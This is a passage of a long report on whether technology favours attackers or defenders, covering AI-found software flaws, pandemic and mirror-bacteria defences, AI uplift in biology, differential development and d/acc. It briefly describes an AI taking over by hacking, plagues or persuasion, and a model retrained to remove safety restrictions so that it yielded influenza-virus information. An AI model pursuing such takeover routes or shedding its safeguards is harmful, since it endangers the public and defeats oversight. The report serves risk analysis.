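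Proofs favour defenders more clearly than better searching for flaws does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for detecting flaws may also help malicious users find and exploit them. A proof that a program can't crash doesn't help someone who wants to crash it. Producing one can still reveal flaws, and Claude found and patched several that had gone unnoticed for years. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, successful verification reduces N, the number of flaws. If it removed 80 of the 100 flaws and each side found 10 of the remaining 20, the attacker would have 5 zero-days instead of 9.

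### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies can also give defenders their strongest models first, so that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Willison described Anthropic's Project Glasswing as restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers.

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how long it lasts compared with the time it takes to install patches. Suppose defenders find the flaws at once and take a month to write patches, after which the share of unpatched targets halves every two months. About 18% of targets are still unpatched when attackers get a similar model if the head start is six months, and 71% if it is two months. On the earlier formula, further searching can eventually help defenders in the first case but helps attackers throughout in the second. A head start that seems generous to the defenders using the model may therefore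 be too short to protect everyone who depends on them.

HAWK is an example of a successful head start. Anthropic used its model before attackers had anything similar, warned the designers privately, and gave them several weeks to respond before publishing. But Anthropic's own staff made the discovery, so it is stronger evidence for companies searching with their own models than for giving outsiders access. Users also had to do almost nothing. For ordinary software, success would be better measured by how many fixes people had installed by the time attackers could find the same flaws than by how many flaws the chosen researchers found.

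A company can't decide by itself how long the head start lasts, because a competitor may release an equally capable model or someone may steal the original. Restricting access also leaves out many of the organisations that most need help, since a small hospital or water company is unlikely to have a research team to put forward for access. Those organisations can still benefit if their suppliers have access, but only after they install their suppliers' updates. Vetting the users also doesn't make the model itself safe, as the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests showed.

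### Threats that nobody can patch

Even in computer security, some damage can't be repaired. Someone can copy an encrypted message today and keep it until a better attack or a quantum computer makes it readable. Switching to stronger encryption protects later messages but not the copy. Messages that must stay secret for decades therefore need the stronger encryption before the attack exists.

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that more effort ends up helping defenders if two conditions hold: a defender who fully covers any one route of attack can block it, and enough investment lets the defender cover every route. They think missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each missile faces one interceptor that stops it nine times out of ten, then on average 1 of 10 missiles gets through, and 100 of 1,000. Defenders can't fill every gap in the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors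 would get in each other's way. So if both sides keep adding missiles, the attacker does better and better.

Covering most routes of attack isn't enough to protect against an existential threat. If an attacker and a defender each find 99 of a program's 100 flaws, the attacker still has about one zero-day on average, and with a danger like Drexler's replicators, a single gap could be catastrophic.

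Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and biology looks less favourable to defenders than software. Defenders own their software, so they can copy it, attack the copies safely and change the original. They cannot change human bodies as freely or as quickly. There may also be too many harmful biological designs to find and counter one by one. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

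A head start may be worth less in biology than in software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that predicts how proteins behave, where even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had developed with a weaker one. A defender who finds a software flaw first usually knows what to repair, but knowing about a biological danger can leave years of work before anyone is protected, unless people have already prepared defences that work against many pathogens.

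## Could biological defences arrive before biological weapons?

A software fix can spread to millions of machines at almost no cost, but in biology the attacker has this advantage. Someone who made a contagious virus would need only a little of it, because every infected person produces more and passes it to others. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the pathogen, design a vaccine, test it, make billions of doses and get them to people in every country.

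The attacker's advantage has limits. Dangerous pathogens are hard to make, and people who try may get caught or infect themselves. Killing everyone is also far harder than starting a pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021, by The Economist's estimate of excess deaths. A pathogen that threatened humanity's survival would have to be vastly deadlier and reach isolated communities.

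### Which parts of making a vaccine can go faster?

The first COVID-19 vaccines set a record for speed.

| Date | Event | Days since the genome was published |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| January 13 | Moderna settles the design of its vaccine | 2 |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| July 27 | Moderna and Pfizer begin large trials | 198 |
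| November 9 | Pfizer announces that its vaccine works | 303 |
| December 2 | Britain authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 326 |
| End of 2021 | About 58% of the world's people have had a dose | 720 |

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, so an AI that did this instantly would have saved only that long. The design was quick because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and the mRNA method. Design can take far longer when earlier research has not provided that groundwork, and there is still no HIV vaccine after four decades of work. Faster science therefore helps with vaccine design mainly if the research is done before the outbreak.

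Most of the 326 days were spent making and testing doses. Volunteers needed two injections three or four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait until enough people in the trial caught the disease. Enrolling more volunteers can shorten that wait, but computers can't speed up the body's immune response. Governments saved months by paying for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which required money and a willingness to risk waste. Delivery was even slower, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

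In 2021 the G7 countries adopted the 100 Days Mission. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* describes its aim as having tests, treatments and vaccines approved and ready for scale-up within 100 days of a threat being identified. The 100 days therefore exclude the time a pathogen spreads unnoticed and the time needed to get these products to billions of people. Health Policy Watch reports that the secretariat's January 2026 review found the target out of reach in many areas, because investment is falling and the work relies on a few funders.

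How much the target would help depends on how fast the disease spreads. Suppose 1,000 people are infected when someone identifies the threat, and the number keeps doubling at a steady rate.

| Infections double every | Infections after 100 days | Infections after 326 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Most of the world | Most of the world |
| 7 days | 20 million | Most of the world |
| 14 days | 140,000 | Most of the world |
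| 28 days | 12,000 | 3.2 million |

Real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, so these figures exaggerate the later spread. They still show that a 100-day vaccine would come too late for a very contagious pathogen unless something else slowed it first.

### Defences that work against many pathogens

A good respirator filters out particles whether or not anyone has identified the virus they carry. Equipment like this can be ready before an attack, so it can protect people while a vaccine is still being developed.

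Modest protection can slow an epidemic a great deal. Suppose each infected person infects three others after five days, so that infections double about every three days. If masks and cleaner air halve transmission, the doubling time rises to about eight and a half days. If they cut it by 60%, the doubling time rises to 19 days, and if they cut it by more than two-thirds, the epidemic shrinks. Two measures that each independently halved transmission would together cut it by 75%, which is enough to shrink the epidemic.

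Few places are ready to do this. In March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the respirators the country would need in a severe pandemic. Reusable respirators would help, since one can last a health worker for months, but people have to own them before the shops run out. Masks also do little at home, because few people wear them there.

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove pathogens from indoor air without anyone having to wear a mask. Some hospitals have long used ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling against tuberculosis, but most buildings have none. Newer "far-UVC" lamps emit light that barely penetrates living skin, so they can shine directly into occupied rooms. In a 2022 experiment, they cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%, even as researchers kept releasing more. Results in real buildings are less impressive. A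 2025 trial in Australian care homes found that ultraviolet units in shared spaces reduced respiratory infections modestly at best, perhaps because residents also caught infections elsewhere.

Sequencing could give earlier warning of outbreaks. Most wastewater programmes test for pathogens already on a list, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a virus that is new or suddenly becoming common. If infections double every week, finding an outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 100,000 gains about 46 days. The United States has pilot projects that sequence wastewater and samples from air travellers, but no country has a system that would reliably catch every new pathogen this early.

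These defences work best against diseases that spread through indoor air, and would do much less against those that spread through food, insects or sex.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

AI models now outscore most virologists on written tests of laboratory virology. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks done at a computer.

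Laboratory work has been harder to improve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to use the equipment.

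Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though it might have had no effect. People with AI also got further through the procedures on average. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that many of them needed to see how to do things by hand.

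The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 AI didn't turn most beginners into virologists within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because models have improved a lot since the trial. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may gain more from good advice. AI can help experts do new things. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using it to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. Such viruses might treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but the result also shows that AI can design working viruses.

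The same AI abilities also help defenders. In 2025 a Stanford-led team reported that AI agents had designed 92 small antibody-like proteins against the COVID-19 virus, two of which bound recent variants better than earlier designs had. METAGENE-1, an AI model released the same year, was trained on more than a trillion letters of genetic sequence from wastewater to help researchers spot unusual pathogens. Neither speeds up trials, manufacturing or delivery, which took up nearly all of the COVID-19 timeline. AI may therefore shorten an attacker's work by a larger share than a vaccine maker's, although the attacker still has to do the laboratory work.

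### Would faster science shorten the danger?

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024, first drafted in 2023), the economist Matt Clancy tries to weigh the benefits of faster science against the risk that it makes such attacks possible sooner. He compares a world where science carries on as usual with one where it stops for a year. The extra year of science eventually makes people about 0.25% richer and lengthens their lives slightly, but it also brings forward a "time of perils", here meaning only the period when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. In the main model, this period begins after about 15 years and lasts until something such as transformative AI changes the world so much that past trends no longer apply.

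A simplified version imagines a parent who cares equally about a child and a grandchild. An extra year of science exposes both to one more year of danger, which adds d to each one's chance of dying, but only the grandchild gets the benefits. If x and y are the proportional gains in the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing from income and health, the parent should want the extra year when

2d < x + y

With Clancy's estimates of 0.125% for x and 0.261% for y, science is worth having if d is below about 0.19%. A fuller model lowers the limit to about 0.13%.

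To estimate d, Clancy used a tournament in which forecasters argued about existential risks and then revised their predictions. Up to 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 14 were biosecurity experts. The superforecasters' answers imply that the time of perils would raise each person's yearly chance of dying by about 0.002%, and the experts' answers imply about 0.04%. Both are well below the limit, so faster science is clearly beneficial if one ignores extinction.

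Including extinction can reverse the result. The table's unit is a year lived by the whole present population at its present level of wellbeing, and humanity's future after the time of perils is assumed to be worth 10,000 such years. The benefits and harms follow from the break-even values in Clancy's more realistic health model.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly extinction risk from engineered pathogens | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
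| Benefit of an extra year of science | 11 days | 8 days |
| Cost in extinction risk | 6 days | 2.3 years |
| Value of the future at which the two balance | 19,000 years | 95 years |

Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are right. Forecasters who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Those who worried most about AI also gave higher odds of disasters like asteroid impacts, which suggests they were pessimistic in general. The midpoints of forecasts by an earlier panel of experts and futurists implied nearly three biological attacks between 2013 and 2022 by the groups the panel considered, and apparently one happened.

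If the experts are right instead, Clancy sees a 50% chance that it is already too late to delay the danger, because biologists have published the necessary discoveries and AI will make them usable. If it isn't too late, Clancy sees a 50% chance that faster science reduces the risk of extinction by ending the dangerous period sooner. Given a 25% chance that the experts are right, that leaves about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5) that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

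The even odds are based on how scientists have responded to past threats. American medical research funding roughly follows the number of people each disease kills, and it rose sharply for infectious diseases after AIDS appeared and again when officials feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about one new scientific paper in twenty was about COVID-19. The forecasters also expected the danger to fall eventually. The experts' answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity will fall from 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13% later in the century.

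This only weakly supports a probability of one-half, though a very different number would be hard to defend. The forecasters didn't say whether science would cause the decline, and research funding doesn't guarantee a defence, as the search for an HIV vaccine shows. Scientists can respond to a first engineered pandemic only if people survive it, but Clancy notes that the forecasters thought a survivable one much more likely than extinction.

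A 6% chance can still matter if the loss is large enough. Multiplying it by the experts' estimated loss of 2.3 years gives about 50 days, several times the benefit. But there is also a 6% chance that faster science reduces a serious extinction risk, and nobody has estimated how much that would be worth. Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals rather than trying to settle the matter by multiplying such uncertain numbers.

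The report's appendix gives another reason why faster progress might favour defenders. Governments and large companies can usually afford new technology years before small groups can. If the number of technologies grows by 3% a year and small groups lag by 20 years, large organisations have 1.8 times as many technologies as small groups. At 6% growth, they have 3.2 times as many. AI could shrink this lead by giving small groups advanced abilities cheaply. If it gave them half of the technologies they lacked, the ratio would drop to 1.3 at 3% growth and 1.5 at 6%. The argument also assumes that only small groups attack and that governments use their technology to build defences.

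### Mirror life

In one case, scientists gave up research on mirror bacteria because they saw no adequate defence against them. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but a few researchers had hoped to, partly to produce mirror molecules for medicines.

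In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, might escape many immune defences in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their handedness. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might not eat them. The bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections across much of the living world. Some of the 38 people who signed the warning had worked towards creating mirror life, and most had initially doubted that it was a serious danger.

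They considered mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror viruses that would attack the bacteria. Each might protect some people or places, but nobody could deploy them across the world's ecosystems fast enough to stop bacteria that were spreading and evolving. Engineering the bacteria to need a nutrient found only in laboratories wouldn't be secure either, because someone could later remove the safeguard. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

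The danger from mirror bacteria remains uncertain. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biochemist Andrew Ellington dissents, saying he expects them to compete poorly with ordinary bacteria. Mirror bacteria couldn't use many natural nutrients, but Adamala and colleagues argue that there are enough nutrients without handedness for them to grow in many environments. Testing this directly would require building the organism.

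So far the restraint seems to have held. Two of the people behind the warning write in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting in February 2025. This is an example of the relinquishment Joy called for, but an unusually easy one. The technology was at least a decade away and few people were working on it. Chemists can also make the useful molecules without a living mirror cell, whereas Joy wanted people to give up research with large commercial rewards.

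Restraint may get harder as biology advances. Adamala and colleagues want most research on mirror molecules and on building ordinary cells from scratch to continue because both are valuable, but they explain that success in both fields would bring mirror bacteria within reach. Faster biology would therefore leave less time to agree on rules, without supplying a defence that could work on the necessary scale. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that defence might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds, so governments can't wait for an accident and then respond.

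Researchers can prepare for mirror organisms without making one. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, describes a proposal to add fluorescent probes to a sample and measure how the light it emits twists, which could reveal mirror molecules. Nobody has tested the method, but its inventors can begin testing it on ordinary cells. Detection might give people time to contain a small release, though it wouldn't protect them from one that had already spread.

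### What would change the balance

Against ordinary pathogens, defenders would gain most from protection in place before an attack, such as respirators in people's homes and clean air in public buildings. Vaccine makers could also prepare for whole families of viruses. About 25 families are known to infect people, and a vaccine tested in advance against one virus might need only small changes to work against another in the same family. Factories and early safety data would then be ready when an outbreak began, although delivering the vaccines would still take time.

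Attackers would gain most from machines that could reliably do laboratory work from written instructions. In the 2025 trial, more than nine in ten people failed to complete the core tasks, with or without AI, and such machines could remove much of that difficulty. Laboratories that rent out automated equipment could reduce this risk by checking their customers and what they order. A new trial that used current models and included trained biologists would show how much the remaining barriers protect people.

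Respirators and vaccines wouldn't be enough against mirror bacteria, because they don't protect crops or wild animals. Experiments with mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, might show that immune systems cope with them better than expected, which would weaken the case for restraint. If the experiments instead showed that immune systems cope badly, the case would be stronger, and it would be useful to know that long before anyone could build the bacteria.

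## Can defensive technology be speeded up on its own?

A government that buys respirators and refuses to fund work on mirror bacteria is speeding up one technology and holding back another. Such choices change the order in which inventions arrive. Supporters of differential technological development think these choices matter more for existential risk than the overall pace of progress.

The idea is much older than its name. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that over 2,200 years ago, followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make conquest impractical.

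The case for caring about the order in which technologies arrive rests on what Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture. He suggests that unless research stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide. If so, they can't keep a dangerous invention away for ever, but they can influence which defences exist when it arrives. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages. If they had, they might have prevented the epidemics that European ships carried to the Americas.

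When Bostrom named the strategy in 2002, he wanted to speed up vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He also wanted more surveillance and more intelligent people, since both might help governments enforce rules. Others later extended the idea beyond inventions. *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's proposal that scientific and philosophical work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capability.

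### Four kinds of technology

In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including Sandberg, turned the strategy into a principle for governments and research funders. Their paper, *Differential technology development*, sorts technologies by their effect on the risk from other technologies.

| Kind | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Makes a disaster more likely or more harmful | Experiments that make a virus more contagious |
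| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Locks that stop people without a code from arming a nuclear weapon |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without changing the dangerous technology | Encryption that quantum computers can't break |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power instead of coal |

Solar power is the best evidence that people can speed up a protective technology on purpose. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut it to about 11% of the starting price. Early support paid for panels that couldn't yet compete, and growing sales then made them cheaper. But solar panels had a large potential market because everyone buys electricity, whereas few people buy respirators in a year without a pandemic.

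Delaying a technology is harder. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the equipment is large and visible, few people want the technology, and one authority makes the decision. A 1995 treaty banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them, and interest in them has stayed low. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because software crosses borders easily. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the 2022 paper, claims only that people can "sometimes" foresee a technology's effects and change its timing.

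Speeding up a defence takes one willing funder, as Yudkowsky's argument about well-funded teams implies. Suppose 20 funders consider a useful defence, and each has a 10% chance of recognising its value. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Sandberg counts this as an advantage of the strategy. But the same calculation applies to mistakes. If each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a defence, the chance that at least one funds it is also 88%. If each has a 1% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one funds the project falls to 18%.

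### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the strategy its best-known slogan, "d/acc", in an essay called "My techno-optimism". The d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for most technology but feared that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity or permanently take away its power.

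In a follow-up, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains what he thinks would go wrong without each part. If people speed up technology without favouring defence, attackers may gain the advantage, and frightened people may accept a permanent ruler in exchange for protection. If they favour defence but put one authority in charge, they depend on its judgement. He complains, for example, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 was airborne. If they give up acceleration, they lose the benefits of growth and fall behind anyone who cheats.

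Decentralising technology doesn't always help defence, though. Publishing the instructions for a vaccine lets clinics everywhere make it, but publishing a method for modifying viruses also helps attackers. Buterin's preference for open technology therefore needs an exception for knowledge that is more useful to attackers than to defenders.

By the start of 2025 the idea had a small community and some funding. Ethereum's 2024 developer conference included a full day of talks on defensive technology. 80,000 Hours advertised "def/acc at EF", a programme from the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, in an interview with Buterin. Balvi, a fund that Buterin started, has given grants to open-source projects, some of which have become successful businesses. Even so, Buterin wrote that the leading projects in most of the fields he cared about, including vaccines, were still proprietary.

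### Hastening particular uses of AI

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. It proposes speeding up three groups of applications:

- tools that help people understand what is coming, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers
- tools that help rivals cooperate, such as automated negotiators and treaty inspectors
- tools for specific dangers, such as automated alignment research and systems that detect new pathogens

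Developers can speed up defensive uses of AI without building a stronger model. Someone who wants an AI negotiator could collect examples of good agreements and write tests that score new ones, so that companies could train a negotiator as soon as their models were capable enough. Others could design the software around the model, persuade companies to reserve computing power for the negotiator, or prepare governments to use it.

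Forethought expects that companies will build the most profitable applications soon anyway, so outsiders might speed these up by only weeks or months. It argues that even this could matter if a protective ability then arrived before the danger it counters. The benefit depends on the hazard during the time saved, so small speed-ups are most valuable if AI is already very dangerous and changing quickly. Removing three months of vulnerability lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.25 percentage points if the hazard is 1% a year, but by about 14 points if it is 5% a month, the level halfway up the capability scale in Gan's model.

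Some of these tools could also be dangerous. Better coordination could help a small group seize power, and a tool for making binding promises could help someone make credible threats. Forethought still thinks that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this area now, and that more than half might reasonably do so later.

### Can anyone tell defence from attack?

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) doubts that people can neatly separate defensive technologies from dangerous ones. He gives the example of a shield against nuclear missiles. It protects the country that builds it, but a rival may fear that this country could now strike first without suffering retaliation. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who immunised one population before infecting another. Bostrom listed surveillance as protective in 2002, while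 Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

Nielsen finds that thoughtful people often consider it obvious whether a particular technology is defensive, but disagree about the answer. This matters because funders already use the distinction between defensive and other technologies to decide what to support.

A technology that helps both attackers and defenders can still be worth speeding up if it helps defenders more. In the earlier example, the window lasts ten years with a hazard of 1% a year, so the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. If a new laboratory tool makes the attack possible four years sooner and the defence seven years sooner, the window shrinks to seven years and the chance falls to 6.8%. If the tool instead brings the attack forward by seven years and the defence by four, the chance rises to 12.2%. Dual use is therefore not a decisive objection, but anyone who wants to speed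 up such a tool has to estimate both effects.

Work done purely for defence can also help attackers. DNA synthesis companies check orders against lists of dangerous pathogens, and an attacker could use those lists to learn what to look for. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army biodefence researcher, whose job had supplied both the expertise and the anthrax.

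Better design can reduce this problem. The SecureDNA project has built a prototype that compares encrypted orders with a hidden list, so the screening service doesn't learn what customers are making and customers don't learn what is on the list. However, this wouldn't stop a trusted insider in a laboratory.

### How well do people need to predict?

Even experts have misjudged important inventions. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber.

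A substitute that solves a known problem can create a new danger. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. Decades later, scientists discovered that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Countries agreed to phase them out, and industry replaced many of them with HFCs, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

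Imperfect forecasts can still be useful. Suppose funders speed up ten technologies, and each correct choice shortens the vulnerability window by a year while each mistake lengthens it by a year. If they choose correctly six times, they shorten the window by two years overall. But if each mistake adds two years, those same choices lengthen the window by two years. Funders therefore need more confidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to reverse.

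Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they come from its defining feature, when it improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release much more energy. He also expects technical solutions to work best when they act directly on the problem and people can agree on how to measure success. Air filters meet both conditions, but alignment research often fails the second because researchers lack agreed tests.

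Nielsen recommends asking several independent groups to judge a technology, and to judge it again as it develops. That would catch some mistakes, but only after the technology had begun to show its effects.

### When safety research speeds up AI

A technique that makes AI safer can also make it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make systems follow human intentions, and it also made those systems much better products. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

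Nielsen argues that companies readily pay for this kind of safety because customers want it. The sales then finance stronger systems, while problems that don't affect customers remain unsolved. He also points out that safety training may not last. In one exercise, participants tried to get a publicly available model to help them obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The original model usually refused, but a version retrained to remove its restrictions gave some participants nearly all the key information.

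Whether such research does more harm than good depends on how much sooner it makes powerful AI arrive. In Binder's model of when to launch a superintelligence, ordinary safety research reduces the risk of a failed launch by about a tenth each year. A technique that cuts that risk by a quarter does as much as about 2.9 years of ordinary research, so it makes people safer if it brings the launch forward by one year, but less safe if it brings it forward by four. This comparison leaves out other dangers, which would favour an earlier launch. The example of human feedback shows that the problem is real, but nobody has measured how far it brought forward powerful AI, so it doesn't establish that the research was a mistake.

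Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests choosing AI applications that contribute little to AI progress in general. A negotiation tool probably wouldn't help anyone train a stronger model. Automated alignment research is harder to defend this way, because a system that can run safety experiments can probably run capability experiments too.

### Who pays for protection?

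The market supplies some kinds of safety well. After crashes ruined sales of the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft because passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. Nielsen contrasts this with harms that are slow, hard to see or spread across many people, such as those from leaded petrol and carbon dioxide. A single buyer gains little by choosing a cleaner product, so manufacturers have little reason to prevent these harms.

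Protection against existential risk has the same problem, as Thorstad pointed out. Suppose a system for detecting new pathogens costs $10 million and is worth $1 million to each of 40 countries. It is worth four times its cost, but no country would pay for it alone.

Buterin has promoted a method called quadratic funding for this kind of project. To decide how much a project should receive, organisers add up the square roots of the donations and square the total. A central fund pays the difference between that amount and the donations. A project with one $100 donation would receive $100, while a project with a hundred $1 donations would receive $10,000. The method favours projects with more donors because their number suggests that many people would benefit. If the central fund is too small to cover the difference, the organisers must scale the payments down.

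Buterin acknowledges that the method tends to reward popular projects over obscure but essential ones. Under his newer proposal, "deep funding", jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to some result. AI models estimate the remaining comparisons, and the organisers give most weight to the models that best match the jurors. This could direct money to neglected software, but jurors can judge past contributions more easily than the value of a defence against something that has never happened.

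He also suggests making owners legally liable for part of the damage if an AI hacks into their machines and uses them to cause a catastrophe. This would give them a reason to install security updates that they now neglect. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker for an existential catastrophe, because no court would be left to hear the case, so the law would have to punish smaller failures that come first.

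*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises the longer-term worry that the strategy relies on people continuing to approve of defensive inventions long after its present supporters have died, even though incentives often shape culture. Liability and public funding partly answer this worry, since they can reward people who don't share the culture, but future governments would have to keep them in place.

### What could get past every defence?

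Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. Better security, biological defences and tools for checking information would each make one of these harder. These protections would work whether a terrorist was using the AI or the AI was pursuing its own goals.

As Kurzweil conceded, however, a superintelligence might find a way around such defences. It might not even need to, because people might willingly give an AI control of companies and armies. Nielsen also warns of "dominant recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods of destruction that no defence could stop. If any exist, people could protect themselves only by not developing the knowledge that leads to them. Mirror bacteria may be close to an example.

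Buterin thought the most compelling response to his first essay was a related objection. If superintelligence is only a few years away, critics argued, people won't have time to build all these defences, so they must also slow AI down. In 2025 he answered that if liability weren't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission each week. He considers this a stopgap, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what needs a supercomputer today. It would also give a few institutions great power over AI, which is hard to avoid if a pause has to apply to everyone.

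Nielsen shares many of these fears but doesn't reject differential development. He favours "coceleration", his term for speeding up safety along with capability, including the kinds of safety that no company can sell. Tanglao (2024), in *Michael Nielsen*, quotes Nielsen's closing advice to work on those kinds of safety and on differential development.

### What people would do differently

In their purest forms, the three approaches to speed lead to different decisions.

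| Decision | General acceleration | Differential development | General slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air in public buildings | Support it like any other technology | Pay to hasten it | See no reason to hurry |
| Experiments that make viruses more contagious | Let them go ahead | Restrict them | Restrict them |
| Better batteries | Hasten them | Mostly leave them alone | Slow them down |
| A tool that finds software flaws | Release it at once | Give it to defenders first | Delay it |
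| A stronger general-purpose AI | Build it as soon as possible | Disputed | Delay it |

Few people hold either extreme position consistently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, for example, favour growth but accept strict limits on dangerous technologies. The choice between the approaches matters most when money is limited, because someone who favours differential development would spend it on air filters rather than on faster research in general.

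Supporters of the strategy disagree about stronger AI because it could help with nearly everything, including attack and defence. Sandberg warns that differential development works less well for such general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be developed early because he expected it to reduce other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as defensive, but he thinks it plausible that humanity will need it to develop other defences. Buterin would avoid highly autonomous agents and instead build AI tools that people direct closely. Favouring defensive technology in every other field therefore does not settle whether to delay superintelligence.

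## How long, if at all, should superintelligence be delayed?

Two of Bostrom's calculations about delay give nearly opposite results. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In 2026 he calculated that it is often best to launch superintelligence within a few years, even at a considerable risk of extinction. The main difference is that the 2003 paper counts potential future people, while the 2026 paper counts only people who already exist.

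### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom begins his 2003 paper by estimating that the stars in our part of the universe could support about 10^23 people at once. Every second of delay in settling them therefore loses roughly 10^14 possible lives, which looks like a case for extreme haste.

A delay loses only part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years, with every year equally valuable. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save 1% of the total value in expectation, which is as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. Galaxies last for many billions of years, so civilisation might too, and the break-even delay may be longer still.

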